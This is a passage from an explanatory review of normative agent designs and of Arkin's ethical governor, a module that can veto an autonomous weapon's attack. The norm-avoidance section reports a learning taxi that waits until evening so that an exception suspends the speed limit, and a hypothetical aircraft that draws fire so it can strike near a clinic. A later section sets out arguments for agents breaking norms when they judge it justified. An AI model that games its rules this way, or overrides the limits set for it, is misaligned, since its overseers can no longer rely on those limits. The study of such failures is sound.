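The agent goes through its rules in order of priority and skips any rule whose conclusion contradicts one it has already accepted. If obligations rank above desires, it accepts "hold fire" and skips "fire". If desires rank higher, the same facts and rules lead it to fire. *A Classification of Cognitive Agents* (Dastani and van der Torre, 2002) classifies agents by how they resolve such conflicts, calling an agent selfish if it puts its desires first and social if it puts its obligations first.

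The ranking of intentions matters too, because an aircraft that ranks them above obligations would carry out a planned strike even after it detected the clinic. This would violate the legal duty to call off an attack when new facts appear. BOID does include feedback loops for considering an action's effects before committing to it. It then hands the chosen goals to an ordinary planner, as Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022) explain in *BOID*, their account of a successor.

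A fixed order is easy to inspect, and no reward is large enough to change it. But even the most trivial obligation outranks the most important desire, and a conflict between two obligations needs a further ranking. Other designs reviewed by Yan and colleagues delete forbidden actions from the agent's options or remove whole plans that contain them. One design, Nu-BDI, ranks plans by how badly they violate the norms and chooses the one that violates them least. Unlike the basic model for the waste-collecting robots, it can still choose a plan when every plan breaks some norm.

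Some agents calculate whether violating a norm is worthwhile, instead of ranking norms above goals. In a model by Fagundes and others, described by Yan and colleagues, the agent compares the expected results of obeying and violating a norm, allowing for the chance that the authorities will not notice a violation. It violates the norm when g > p × s, where g is the gain from the violation, p the chance of detection and s the loss from the sanction. With a fine of 50 and a one-in-five chance of detection, it will break the rule for any gain above 10. Criado Pacheco's n-BDI agent uses a broader calculation, in which willingness to comply depends on quantities for interest, expectation and emotion.

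### Pinocchio and the judge

All these agents choose among rules and plans that somebody wrote. A reinforcement-learning agent instead tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and learns a Q-value for each action in each situation. The Q-value is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then acts as well as it can, with later rewards usually counting for less. Nothing in this process makes the agent follow norms. Alcaraz compares the agent to Pinocchio, who needs Jiminy Cricket as a conscience, and in the thesis, a judge plays that role.

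The judge contains a model of each stakeholder, called an avatar, which holds counts-as rules and arguments about when a norm applies. For example, one norm says that a car must not stop on the road. The taxi company's avatar argues that the car is a taxi, which would be an exception. The police avatar replies that there is a parking place nearby, which defeats the taxi company's argument and restores the norm. The judge collects the arguments that fit the current situation and works out which survive, starting with the arguments that nothing attacks and adding those they defend. It returns −1 if the norm survives and the agent has not complied, and 0 otherwise.

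From these signals the agent learns a second set of Q-values, for expected violations. To choose an action, it keeps only those with the fewest expected violations and then takes the one with the highest expected reward. In Alcaraz's example, a taxi in a 50 km/h zone has to pick up a customer:

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
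| Drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The taxi drives at 50 km/h. Alcaraz keeps reward and violations separate because, in a simpler design that subtracted a penalty from the reward for each violation, a large enough reward could outweigh any penalty.

Alcaraz tested the design on a simulated taxi in a ten-by-ten grid, with three norms and two stakeholders. Training took two million steps, or about ten minutes on an ordinary processor. The trained taxi violated no norms in either version of the task. It scored 77 points in the first, where the most it could earn without a violation was 79, and reached the maximum of 140.5 in the second. The taxi also adapted in a test where an operator could sometimes switch the speed limit back on when an exception would have suspended it. Under a looser selection rule that tolerates one violation, the taxi cut across the pavement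 to earn more points.

In the second version, the taxi got its perfect score by waiting until evening to fetch its passenger. A taxi carrying a passenger in the evening counted as late, and lateness suspended the speed limit. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance, in which an agent brings about an exception so that it can do what the norm would otherwise forbid. Similarly, if an armed autonomous aircraft may fire near a clinic only in self-defence, but earns reward for destroying launchers, it might learn to fly low and draw fire so that it can fire back.

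To counter this, Alcaraz treats an agent as responsible for an exception if another available action would have made the exception less likely. Under the most elaborate of three remedies, the agent does not exploit such an exception unless it arose while it was legitimately pursuing another goal. The remedies were tested on six small cases, including one with a tram that waits at a stop until it is late enough to be allowed to speed. A policy that only maximised reward behaved correctly in one case, and the three remedies did so in four, five and six. The perfect result is encouraging but modest, because every action in these cases has one certain outcome, the most successful method needs someone to label the goals in advance, and Alcaraz acknowledges that readers may disagree about the correct answer in one case.

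Other limits matter more for a weapon. The thesis gives no formal guarantee of the agent's behaviour. An operator can switch a norm on or off after training but cannot add one, because the agent would not be able to apply it. This is a problem because rules of engagement can change overnight. The basic version also counts violations without weighing them, so breaking a speed limit and hitting a clinic would each count as one violation. Weights or a ranking would fix that, but someone would have to supply them. The designer can also remove the avatars after training and reconnect them after an accident so that investigators can check which norms applied, which looks useful for weapons.

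### Where the norms come from

Someone had to write the taxi's three norms, but researchers have also looked for ways to generate norms automatically, either before or while a system runs.

The classic off-line method is the social law, which forbids certain actions in certain states. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, studied laws that let programs by different programmers coexist, using mobile robots as an example. A good law forbids enough to prevent collisions but still lets every robot reach its goals. A rule to keep to the right may do both, while a ban on all movement would only prevent collisions.

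Finding a useful law automatically is NP-complete in general, though it is much easier under certain restrictions. Each additional combination of state and action that the designer could forbid doubles the number of possible laws. A slow search is tolerable when the law is designed in advance, because it can run for days before an aircraft launches.

These laws never change, which sometimes makes them inadequate. In *Normative Multiagent Systems*, Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2016) imagine a producer who can serve only one of two returning customers at a time. If a law forbids serving one of them when both are waiting, that customer never gets anything. Without a law, the producer might still neglect one of them forever. The solution is a norm that changes after each round, so that the customers take turns. Huang and colleagues also mention societies whose norms differ between peacetime and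 wartime. With changing norms, synthesis becomes EXPTIME-complete, so it provably takes exponential time in the worst case.

The same team asks whether a newcomer could work out the current norms by taking part for a while. A program can quickly check whether the newcomer will succeed however it behaves, but checking whether a clever newcomer could succeed is harder (PSPACE-complete). Learning the rules by taking part seems a bad idea for armed aircraft anyway, and an allied aircraft joining a mission should receive them beforehand.

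Social laws would suit keeping friendly aircraft out of each other's way. They assume that agents obey the designer, and Tennenholtz (1998) notes that when agents have different designers, obeying some laws may be irrational for some agents. An air force that controls all its own aircraft largely avoids this problem. But it cannot count on the enemy to obey, so a law that is safe only if everyone follows it would fail in combat.

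On-line synthesis creates norms while the system runs. Most of the methods that Morris-Martin and colleagues review use a central program that monitors the whole system. When it detects an actual or possible conflict, it may forbid the action that an agent took just before. The reviewers would rather let the agents themselves request changes. Special "synthesizer" agents would draft a norm and vote on it, and an "Oracle" would give final approval. They report no test results for this proposal and warn that taking humans out of norm-making brings risks. In a weapon, on-line synthesis would be dangerous if the program had to detect a strike on a clinic before forbidding one. It could run in a simulator instead, with lawyers reviewing the rules it suggests.

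Norms can also emerge without a lawmaker. *Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems* (Mashayekhi, Ajmeri and colleagues, 2020) tests a framework called Cha on a simulated traffic intersection. An agent that foresees a conflict starts with a neutral rule that it may go in that situation. It tries both going and not going, and learns which gives better results. As experience accumulates, the permission becomes an obligation or a prohibition. Agents pass their experience on to newcomers with the same goals.

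Such a norm could leave one car waiting forever while traffic passes in the other direction, so Cha adds a term for "guilt". If another car's costs exceed an agent's own by more than a set threshold, the reward for insisting on right of way falls until the agent yields. This improved both total welfare and fairness in the simulations. But the process judges a norm by its results for the participating agents, who do not include the patients in the clinic. A fleet of aircraft could therefore settle on a norm that worked very well for the fleet but broke the law of war.

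### Sanctions for a machine

Sanctions raise a different problem, because a fine or a prison sentence does not deter an aircraft. The designer can include a sanction in the aircraft's calculations as a penalty, but by the formula g > p × s, the aircraft would still violate the norm if the target were valuable enough or the chance of detection low enough. Raising the penalty helps only as long as nobody also raises the value of targets. A strict ranking, as in BOID or Alcaraz's taxi, avoids this trade-off.

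The yogurt plant's kind of sanction makes more sense. A commander can ground an aircraft that fails to give a warning, have technicians recalibrate its sensors, or withdraw it for good. If the fault lies in shared software, the commander should ground the whole fleet. These measures can't undo the harm to the first clinic, but they help protect others. Punishment can't deter the aircraft, but it can still deter those responsible for it, such as the officer who activated it or the company that built it. A log of active norms, deadlines and recorded facts could serve as evidence in their cases.

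Regimentation is the more natural choice for the gravest prohibitions. The usual objection, that an institution such as an auction house cannot reprogram its visitors, has less force for autonomous weapons because a military controls the software of its own weapons. It can place a module that vetoes unlawful attacks between the decision to fire and the trigger.

Duties to act are harder to regiment. A lock can stop a launch, but it cannot make the aircraft send a warning. The designer can make the warning a condition of launch, but that is stricter than the Protocol, which does not require a warning when circumstances do not permit one, and it would let some launchers escape. The condition also does nothing after launch, when the aircraft may need to steer the missile away because a bus has pulled up beside the target. A lock also relies on the same recorded facts as the rest of the system,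 so it will open if the software has recorded the clinic as a warehouse.

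## How values are represented and used to judge norms

A lock on a weapon's trigger applies its rule even when doing so defeats the rule's purpose. Bench-Capon and Modgil, in *When and How to Violate Norms*, give the example of a park that uses bollards to keep vehicles out. The bollards make visitors safer, but they also block the ambulance when a visitor has a heart attack. A park keeper would let the ambulance through, knowing that the bollards are there to keep visitors safe. Software can do the same only if it represents the value behind the norm as well as the norm itself.

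### The case for breaking norms

Bench-Capon and Modgil argue that agents should be able to violate their norms when there is good reason to. They adopt the philosopher R. M. Hare's idea that sensible people work through a hard moral question once and keep the answer as a norm, a fairly general principle that saves them from starting again each time. The norm works well until they meet a case nobody anticipated.

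Neither regimentation nor enforcement works well when an agent should violate a norm. A designer who regiments a norm can prove that the system never reaches a bad state, but only for the situations in the designer's model. A sanction penalises the agent even if the violation is right. Bench-Capon and Modgil conclude that an agent in an open environment must be able to reason from values about what to do, without relying on norms. It can then justify a violation and choose the least harmful way to commit it.

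They mention warfare alongside self-driving cars as a reason to build norms into technology, but the argument is weaker for weapons. Suppose the rules of engagement forbid any strike within 500 metres of a medical building, and a rocket launcher beside a clinic is about to fire at a crowded town. The rule exists to protect civilians, and a strike might save more of them than it harms, as in the ambulance example. But that justification depends on the aircraft's estimates of where the rockets will land and who is near the clinic, and nobody can undo the strike if those estimates are wrong. The law of war leaves even less room for breaking a rule. States wrote exceptions for military necessity into the rules where they wanted them, so lawyers generally reject necessity as an excuse for breaking the other rules.

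A designer could accept the argument only for holding fire, so that the aircraft could disobey an order to attack but never a prohibition on attacking. People would die whenever holding fire was the mistake, but this rule fits a body of law that mostly restricts attacks and rarely requires them.

### Labels and an ordering

The simplest way to represent values is with labels. The designer maps the possible states and the combined actions that lead from one state to another, then labels each step as promoting, demoting or not changing each value. In Aesop's fable, a grasshopper sings all summer and in winter begs food from an ant that has stored some. The ant's refusal would be labelled as promoting pleasure for the ant, which keeps its feast, and demoting life for the grasshopper, which starves.

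Each label supplies an argument for or against an action, and the arguments attack one another. An attack succeeds unless the attacked argument's value ranks above the attacker's in an ordering of the values, which this literature calls an audience. If the audience ranks life above pleasure, "give, or the grasshopper will die" defeats "refuse, and enjoy the feast".

Bench-Capon and Modgil apply the method to a driver in Britain, where the rule is to keep left. A stationary obstacle blocks the lane, another car is approaching in the opposite lane, and both drivers can still stop safely. Each driver can continue, slow down, stop, change lane or mount the pavement, which makes 25 combinations. The values are each driver's progress and safety and the safety of pedestrians. The combinations reduce to a few outcomes:

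| The driver | The oncoming car | Values demoted |
|---|---|---|
| Continues or slows, and hits the obstacle | Does anything | The driver's progress and safety |
| Stops | Does anything | The driver's progress |
| Changes lane | Continues or slows, so the cars collide | Both drivers' progress and safety |
| Changes lane | Stops | The other driver's progress |
| Changes lane | Changes lane too | The other driver's progress and safety |
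| Changes lane | Mounts the pavement | Possibly pedestrians' safety |
| Mounts the pavement | Does anything | Possibly pedestrians' safety |

Keeping left demotes at least progress, even though progress is one of the values the rule serves. If safety ranks above progress, the driver should still stop, because changing lane risks a head-on collision with the oncoming car. Without that car, changing lane demotes no value, so the driver should break the rule by changing lane rather than by mounting the pavement. A lawyer might call this an exception instead of a violation. Bench-Capon and Modgil deliberately ignore the difference because no list of exceptions is ever complete.

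An agent can use labels to compare any two actions whose effects the designer has marked, but the labels record only the direction of an effect. Hitting one pedestrian and hitting ten get the same label, because both demote pedestrians' safety. An ordering also cannot determine how likely it must be that the other driver will stop before a lane change counts as acceptable. Setting that threshold requires probabilities and some measure of how bad a collision would be.

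### Which orderings are acceptable

A reckless driver who ranks personal progress above everyone's safety could use the same software to justify pulling out. The method therefore needs a test for acceptable value orderings, and Bench-Capon and Modgil discuss two conditions. The first is that people should not rank their own lesser values above more important values of others. The second is that if life comes first, it should not matter whose life it is. Under this test, the ant in Aesop's fable has to feed the grasshopper.

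The verdict depends on which value an action is labelled as promoting. The grasshopper knew that winter was coming and chose to live off the ant's work, so the designer could label the ant's refusal to help as promoting justice. Ranking justice above mercy seems legitimate, and the ant may then let the grasshopper starve. A test that checks only how values are ranked can't detect the relabelling. A commander who wanted a strike approved could likewise relabel a convenience as a necessity.

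Several orderings may also pass the test. If the ant has promised to pay the grasshopper for singing and the harvest then fails, the ant must choose between keeping its word and staying alive. Bench-Capon and Modgil think it could justify either choice. They suggest taking orderings from court decisions and from stories that teach morals, though these sources may also fit more than one ordering. They do not propose machine learning for this, because machine learning finds patterns in many ordinary cases and norm-breaking concerns exceptional ones.

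The second condition cannot apply to war unchanged, since the law allows soldiers to kill enemy soldiers. How much risk an army's own soldiers should accept to spare foreign civilians is also disputed. A machine's own survival is easier to rank than a human's, however. Bench-Capon and Modgil note that a software agent's life has little value because someone can easily replace the agent. Saving an uncrewed aircraft is therefore a much weaker reason to fire near a clinic than saving a pilot.

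### Values as goals

Montes and colleagues object that when a programmer labels an option "safety", the agent has no information about what safety is. Their design represents a value as a goal the agent can measure. An agent that values economic equality, for example, could calculate the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same wealth and approaches 1 when one person has everything.

Goals in AI are traditionally either met or not met. Montes and colleagues instead use degrees of satisfaction, with a threshold that reflects how important the value is to the agent. The higher an agent ranks equality, the lower the Gini index at which it reacts. Agents with such goals can compare states that no programmer has labelled.

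The threshold is a poor way to represent some legal duties. If the patrol aircraft has a goal for civilian safety and a plan meets the threshold, the aircraft has no reason to look for a safer plan. But the duty to take precautions applies even when the expected harm is already small.

Someone also has to choose the formula for measuring a value. Osman (2025), in *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems*, points out that economists measure income inequality with the Gini index, the Palma ratio, the Theil index and many other equations. These measures can give different results. For example, the Palma ratio compares only the richest tenth with the poorest two-fifths, so a transfer of money within the middle class changes the Gini index but not the Palma ratio.

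Osman proposes learning the formula from the people concerned. In a project with Hospital del Mar in Barcelona, doctors read patient cases and mark whether the treatment promoted, demoted or did not affect each of four values: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. A program will then search for the formulas that best fit their answers. The result will describe doctors' understanding of patient autonomy, which may differ from patients' own.

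### Taxonomies and ontologies

In *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, Osman and d'Inverno (2024) use a taxonomy to try to keep visible the choices that a single formula hides. The abstract value is at the top, more specific versions of it are below, and measurable properties are at the bottom. Their example is uHelp, an app for finding help with everyday tasks. A community of single mothers understood fairness as balanced give and take. For a group supporting older people, who mostly ask for help and seldom offer it, fairness meant dividing the work evenly among the volunteers. Both versions fit into one taxonomy, and each community assigns zero importance to the branches it doesn't want.

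The program scores a community's behaviour by multiplying the satisfaction of each property by its importance and averaging the results. If give and take has importance 1 and satisfaction 0.5, and division of labour has importance 0.5 and satisfaction 0.9, the score is (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) / 2 = 0.475. Perfect satisfaction of both would score 0.75, so scores from taxonomies with different weights aren't directly comparable. Averaging also lets a good result on one property make up for a bad one on another. If "civilian safety" included both "no strikes on clinics" and "few broken windows", a high score for windows could partly offset a low score for clinics.

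It is easy to make mistakes when translating a value from words into a formula. Osman and d'Inverno describe the give-and-take property as not asking for more help than one volunteers, but their formula, requests / offers > 1, is true of people who ask for more than they offer. The error is harmless in an example with the description beside it, but in a weapon, a reversed inequality in a limit on civilian harm could reward actions that exceed the limit.

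Many designers take their list of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory names ten broad human values, such as security, achievement and benevolence. *SOLAR* (2025) sorts them into four groups: openness to change, self-enhancement, conservation and self-transcendence. Schwartz arranged the values in a circle because pursuing one value tends to help its neighbours and hinder the values opposite. Computer scientists often use the list without these relationships. For example, *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (2026) uses a refined list of 19 values to classify political texts, but treats each as an independent label. *On Conforming and Conflicting Values* (2019) criticises the usual treatment of values as abstract entities with an ordering. It formalises Schwartz's claim about conflict and finds that some pairs of values are always in conflict. An agent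 given such a pair is unlikely to have actions that serve both.

A list of human values may also be incomplete for machines. *Values in the Wild* (2025) identifies 3,307 values that the AI model Claude expressed in real conversations and sorts them into a hierarchy. The hierarchy seems to contain an equivalent for each of Schwartz's values, but it also contains values such as "logical coherence", which few of the human frameworks include. It describes what one assistant expressed, so it doesn't show what an agent ought to value.

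An ontology, which is broader than a taxonomy, is a machine-readable vocabulary of the kinds of things in a field and the relations between them. In *An Ontology for Value Awareness Engineering*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues built one for agents, norms, values, outcomes and the statements agents make about them, and used it to restate three earlier designs. They found that researchers lack common terms even for basic notions. Some designers assess how well the actions or norms themselves fit a value, while others assess the resulting states. An ontology lets researchers compare such designs and record who made which claim about a value, but it can't determine which claim is right or which value matters more.

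### How well a norm serves a value

Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment*, represent a value as a set of numbers. For any two states s and s′, Prf(s, s′) is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how much better s′ is than s according to one agent's view of that value. To judge a norm, a program works out how the world could develop with the norm in force. Each possible course of events is a path, made up of steps from one state to the next. The norm's alignment with the value is the average preference per step:

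Alignment = (sum of Prf(s, s′) over every step of every path) / (total number of steps)

A positive result means that the norm tends to lead to states that are better according to that value, and a negative result means that it tends to lead to worse ones. To compare two norms, the program subtracts one norm's alignment from the other's.

Suppose a proposed norm tells the patrol aircraft not to strike a launcher until it reaches open ground, and the value is civilian safety. Assume two possible paths with two steps each:

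1. The launcher drives into the fields (0), and the aircraft destroys it there (+0.6).
2. The launcher stays where it is (0), and then fires at a town (−0.8).

The alignment is (0 + 0.6 + 0 − 0.8) / 4 = −0.05, so the norm looks slightly harmful. But this gives both paths equal weight. If launchers drive off nine times out of ten, the weighted result is (0.9 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 0.8) / 2 = 0.23, and the norm looks good. Sierra and colleagues acknowledge that equal probabilities are unrealistic and suggest giving less weight to unlikely paths. For a weapon, somebody would have to estimate those probabilities, which includes predicting how the enemy will react once it learns about the norm.

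The average is also the same whether ten steps contain one disaster of −1 or ten small nuisances of −0.1. Because most worlds have too many paths to check, Sierra and colleagues also propose sampling paths at random. Their test used 20,000 samples, which would probably miss a disaster that occurs on one path in 100,000.

The result of that test depends heavily on how the value is defined. In one example, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. They get 6 each if both cooperate and 3 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 9. The candidate norms are no tax, a flat tax of one third, and a progressive tax that takes 3 from a gain of 6 and 5 from a gain of 9. Sierra and colleagues define the value, "equality", in four ways, ranging from preferring a smaller relative gap between the players to preferring more money for oneself regardless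 of the gap.

When one player always cooperated and the other chose at random, the progressive tax ranked first under the strict definition of equality. No tax and the flat tax tied, because a flat tax shrinks both players' gains in the same proportion and leaves the relative gap unchanged. Under the selfish definition, the cooperating player's ranking put no tax first, the flat tax second and the progressive tax last. Few people would call the selfish version equality, but the program cannot check whether a definition fits the name of the value.

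### Choosing norms that serve several values

A real body of rules has to serve several values at once, and its norms have to fit together. Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, turn the choice into an optimisation problem. They start from actions instead of states. For each value, someone scores how praiseworthy it is to perform an action and how praiseworthy it is to skip it, both from −1 to 1. An obligation to perform the action then promotes the value by

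(score for performing − score for skipping) / 2.

A prohibition gets the same number with the opposite sign, and a permission gets a fraction of the obligation's number, which the designer chooses.

In one example, agents walk along a path that rubbish may block, and the values are civility and timeliness. For civility, cleaning up rubbish that is in the way scores 0.8 and skipping it scores 0, so obliging agents to clean it up promotes civility by 0.4. For timeliness, cleaning up scores −0.5 and skipping it scores 0.5, so the obligation demotes timeliness by 0.5. The program turns the ranking of the values into weights, here 2 for the higher value and 1 for the lower, and adds up the weighted results. Permissions count in full in this example.

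| Candidate norm | Civility | Timeliness | Total if civility ranks first | Total if timeliness ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents must clean up rubbish in their way | 0.4 | −0.5 | **0.3** | −0.6 |
| Agents must clean up all rubbish they see | 0.5 | −1 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Agents may kick rubbish out of their way | −1 | 1 | −1 | **1** |

The program finds the set of norms with the highest total, subject to two constraints. It can't select two incompatible norms, such as an obligation to clean up rubbish and a permission to kick it aside. It also can't select two norms if one makes the other redundant, as an obligation to clean up all rubbish makes an obligation to clean up rubbish in the way redundant. In this example the constraints rule out every pair, so the program can select at most one norm. It selects the obligation to clean up rubbish in the way if civility ranks first, and the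 permission to kick it aside if the order is reversed.

The result depends on the values' weights as well as their ranking. If timeliness has a weight of 1 and civility has a weight between 1 and 1.25, every norm has a negative total and the best choice is no norm. If civility's weight is between 1.25 and 5, agents must clean up what is in their way, and above 5 they must clean up everything. Civility ranks above timeliness in all three cases, and Serramia and colleagues acknowledge that there is no universal way to set the weights. A lower-ranked value can also outweigh a higher-ranked one if a norm affects the lower-ranked value strongly enough.

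Weighting values presupposes that they are comparable. Some philosophers think that certain values are incommensurable, meaning that they cannot be traded off against each other, and *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (2024) lists this among the open disputes about human values. Sierra and colleagues concede that a designer who judges values by consequences must eventually treat them as commensurable. Serramia and colleagues require a complete ranking because a partial one would force them to make arbitrary assumptions about the unranked values. A designer who thinks that two values are incommensurable must therefore rank them anyway or use another method. This problem is especially serious when designers apply graded values to individual attacks, where the values include human lives and military gains.

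The method also adds up the norms' totals as if their effects were independent. But a duty to warn the clinic achieves little without a duty to wait while people take cover, and waiting achieves nothing without a warning. The designer would have to enter the two duties as a single norm.

### Whose values count

Serramia and colleagues tested their method on data from the 2017 European Values Study, a large survey. They used it to choose norms on adoption by homosexual couples and on divorce for Sweden, Albania and the Czech Republic, based on the values of religion and permissiveness. The weight of religion in each country was the share of respondents who called it important: 31 per cent in Sweden, 22 per cent in the Czech Republic and 72 per cent in Albania. Permissiveness received the remaining weight. The recommended norms permitted both adoption and divorce in Sweden and the Czech Republic,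 and prohibited both in Albania.

The difference came more from what people understood by the two values than from how they ranked them. Respondents in Sweden who considered religion important tended to view homosexual parents favourably (0.44), while respondents in Albania who considered it unimportant did not (−0.58). In each country, either ranking would have produced the same recommendation.

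The recommendation for Albania also shows a moral problem with adding up preferences. Unhappily married people would lose the right to divorce because enough other people disapproved of it. Serramia and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is inherently utilitarian and that critics of utilitarianism will object to it.

Sierra and colleagues point out that the order in which scores are combined can decide the outcome. Suppose two officers assess a new rule of engagement by its effects on civilian safety and on the safety of their own troops. The first officer scores it 0.8 for civilians and −0.4 for troops, and the second scores it −0.4 and 0.8. The software combines values cautiously, by taking the lower score, and combines the officers' scores by averaging. If it combines each officer's values first, both officers end up at −0.4 and the rule fails. If it averages the officers' scores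 for each value first, both values end up at 0.2 and the rule passes. Using averages for both steps would remove the discrepancy, but a high score on one value could then offset a low score on the other.

Osman and d'Inverno leave the choice of who sets the values to each field of use. A company might set the values of its care robot, an elected board those of a hospital, and the users those of an app. For a weapon, the decision would presumably fall to a government, perhaps after researchers had consulted soldiers and the public. The people living near the launcher would have no say, although their safety is at stake. The law of war protects them regardless of how a majority elsewhere ranks their safety. A designer who wants to respect this protection should exclude unlawful norms before the calculation starts and use values only to choose among the remaining norms.

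## The ethical governor, a module that can veto an attack

For every attack, the best-known design for a law-abiding autonomous weapon rules out unlawful strikes before comparing the harm of the remaining ones. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed the project to the US Army Research Office in 2006 and received $300,000 over three years, according to Communications of the ACM. His group demonstrated a prototype in 2009. Its central part was the ethical governor, a module that checks a proposed use of force against coded constraints and blocks it if it violates them. Dennis and Fisher (2018) note in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* that the governor is generally credited as the first working program for ethical reasoning by a machine.

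The governor is named after the device that kept James Watt's steam engines within a safe range of speed. It sits between the software that controls the aircraft's behaviour and the weapons, and examines only lethal actions. Because it is a form of regimentation, the rest of the software can be as aggressive as its designers like. In the demonstrations, the controller tried to attack every enemy target it recognised.

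### From a sensor reading to a verdict

Suppose the patrol aircraft's controller orders a strike on the launcher near the clinic. The governor handles the order as follows:

1. The perception software reports a class and a certainty score, such as (combatant, 0.9). The governor compares the score with a threshold that someone set for this mission before take-off. If the threshold is 0.95, the attack stops here, and the aircraft can manoeuvre for a better look.
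2. If the score is high enough, an evidence generator turns sensor readings, mission data and outside intelligence into logical assertions, such as "target discriminated" (meaning identified), "target within kill zone" and "target near medical facility".
3. The governor retrieves the active constraints. Long-term memory holds those from the law of war, and changing them takes two authorisations. Short-term memory holds the mission's rules of engagement.
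4. An interpreter tests the constraints against the assertions.
5. If the attack passes, the governor looks for the weapon and release position that would do the least harm. Only then does it let the order through to the weapons.

Each time the controller proposes an attack, the governor repeats the check with new evidence. If it blocks the attack, the aircraft continues its mission, and the planning software and the operator are told which constraint was responsible.

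The perception software assigns the status "combatant" before any of the logic runs, so some of the hardest legal judgement has already been made by then. The certainty score is also lost after the first step, which turns both 0.96 and 0.99 into "target discriminated".

Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, give this example of a constraint:

| Field | Entry |
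|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Activity | Active |
| Brief description | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | Cultural property, including buildings for religion, art or science, is off limits to attack |
| Logical form | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

The classification field sorts constraints into groups such as discrimination and proportionality so that the interpreter can process them in order. The descriptions are for human readers, and the interpreter evaluates only the logical form. In this example, the description protects the building, but the formula is stricter and also protects enemy soldiers near it. Somebody has to decide what distance counts as "near".

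The record is also simpler than the norms that programmers write for electronic institutions. It has no deadline or sanction, and its type can only be a prohibition on lethal force or an obligation to use it, so it cannot express a duty to warn the clinic.

### Two conditions for firing

The governor permits an attack only if no active prohibition applies and at least one obligation to fire does. If the rules of engagement require the aircraft to destroy launchers but forbid strikes near clinics, it holds fire on a launcher near a clinic. It also holds fire if no rule forbids or requires the attack. Because prohibitions always override obligations, the governor avoids the contradiction that conflicting obligations cause in standard deontic logic.

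Arkin, Wagner and Duncan explain in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* why an attack should require a written obligation as well as permission. The mission orders must then state exactly which targets the aircraft should engage, and investigators can trace a strike to the people who wrote and accepted those orders.

The second condition makes inaction the default when the orders are incomplete, but it doesn't protect against missing facts. If the evidence generator misses the clinic, the obligation to destroy launchers applies but the prohibition does not, and the aircraft fires.

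The prototype used ordinary propositional logic for this part, although diagrams of the design label it "deontic logic". "Obligation" and "prohibition" are tags that determine how the program uses a formula, and the interpreter cannot derive one obligation from another or work out what follows from a violation. Arkin and colleagues later argued that a weapon needs only first-order predicate logic, because the law of war and the rules of engagement state fairly clearly which actions they require or forbid. Their argument is plausible for a ban on attacking hospitals, but much less so for a duty to take every feasible precaution.

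### Choosing a weapon

The governor next searches for an acceptable way to carry out the attack. It starts with the most effective weapon on board and goes through the release positions from which that weapon would destroy the target. It discards positions that violate a prohibition. For the rest, it estimates the casualties and damage to buildings and keeps the position with the lowest total. If that total is too high for the importance of the target, it moves on to a less effective weapon. If no weapon qualifies, it blocks the attack.

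The prototype used invented figures for the weapons, here converted from feet:

| Weapon | Effectiveness against a small convoy | Radius for combatants | Radius for civilians | Radius for buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.15 m | 0.3 m | 0.15 m |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 3 m | 6 m | 3 m |
| GBU-12 bomb | 90% | 300 m | 600 m | 150 m |

The limit on harm came from a table, also hypothetical, with five levels of military necessity. The governor allowed no collateral damage at level 1, low damage at level 2, medium damage at levels 3 and 4, and high damage at level 5. Since "high" was the top category, the most important targets had no upper limit.

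The launcher stands 80 metres from the clinic, so a bomb aimed directly at it would damage the building, which the governor forbids. But the bomb could still destroy the launcher if it landed 300 metres away on the far side from the clinic, 380 metres from the building. The building would then be safe, but the people walking in and out would still be within the 600-metre radius for civilians.

If the launcher is a level 2 target and there are many people at the clinic, the governor rejects the bomb and tries the missile, which endangers nobody more than 6 metres away. If the launcher is a level 5 target, the governor accepts the bomb and stops searching, so it never compares the bomb with the missile. The procedure therefore minimises harm only among the release positions for one weapon, which falls short of the duty to take precautions.

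This gap is odd because the group wanted to go further than the law. It adopted the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle of double intention, which requires soldiers to try to reduce civilian deaths rather than simply tolerate those they did not intend. A revised search could test every weapon before choosing one.

### The funeral and the convoy

Arkin's group tested the governor in MissionLab, a program for planning and simulating robot missions. A simulated aircraft carrying four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs patrolled an area with two kill zones.

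In one demonstration, the system found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery inside a kill zone. The controller ordered an attack, but the governor classed the cemetery as a cultural landmark and blocked the attack. The scenario was loosely based on a real case from 2006, when the US military decided not to bomb Taliban fighters at a funeral.

In another scenario, an enemy convoy had stopped with a hospital to its west, a crowded apartment building to its north and an occupied taxi to its south. No prohibition ruled out the target, and the order "enemy convoys must be engaged" required an attack. The governor rejected release positions that would have damaged the hospital or the apartment building, then found one for a GBU-12 bomb that spared both. It permitted the strike even though the people in the taxi might die, because the target was important enough to allow limited harm and no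 position eliminated the risk.

A human pilot might have waited for the taxi to leave. The governor searched through different weapons and positions but not different times, so it couldn't find this option.

The scenarios varied the target and its surroundings and showed that the program followed its rules. They did not test whether it could recognise a cemetery or a convoy. Dennis and Fisher point out that the scenarios supplied the necessary information in advance. The group also did not measure how often the governor would err with faulty sensor data, or compare its decisions with those of human pilots.

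### Operators, overrides and guilt

Before a mission, a second module, the responsibility advisor, shows the operator what the aircraft will have to do. The operator logs in, chooses a mission that a commander has approved, and reads the obligations to fire one at a time, with related cases from the news. The advisor then displays any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. The operator clicks a button to accept each item, then types a name to take responsibility for the mission.

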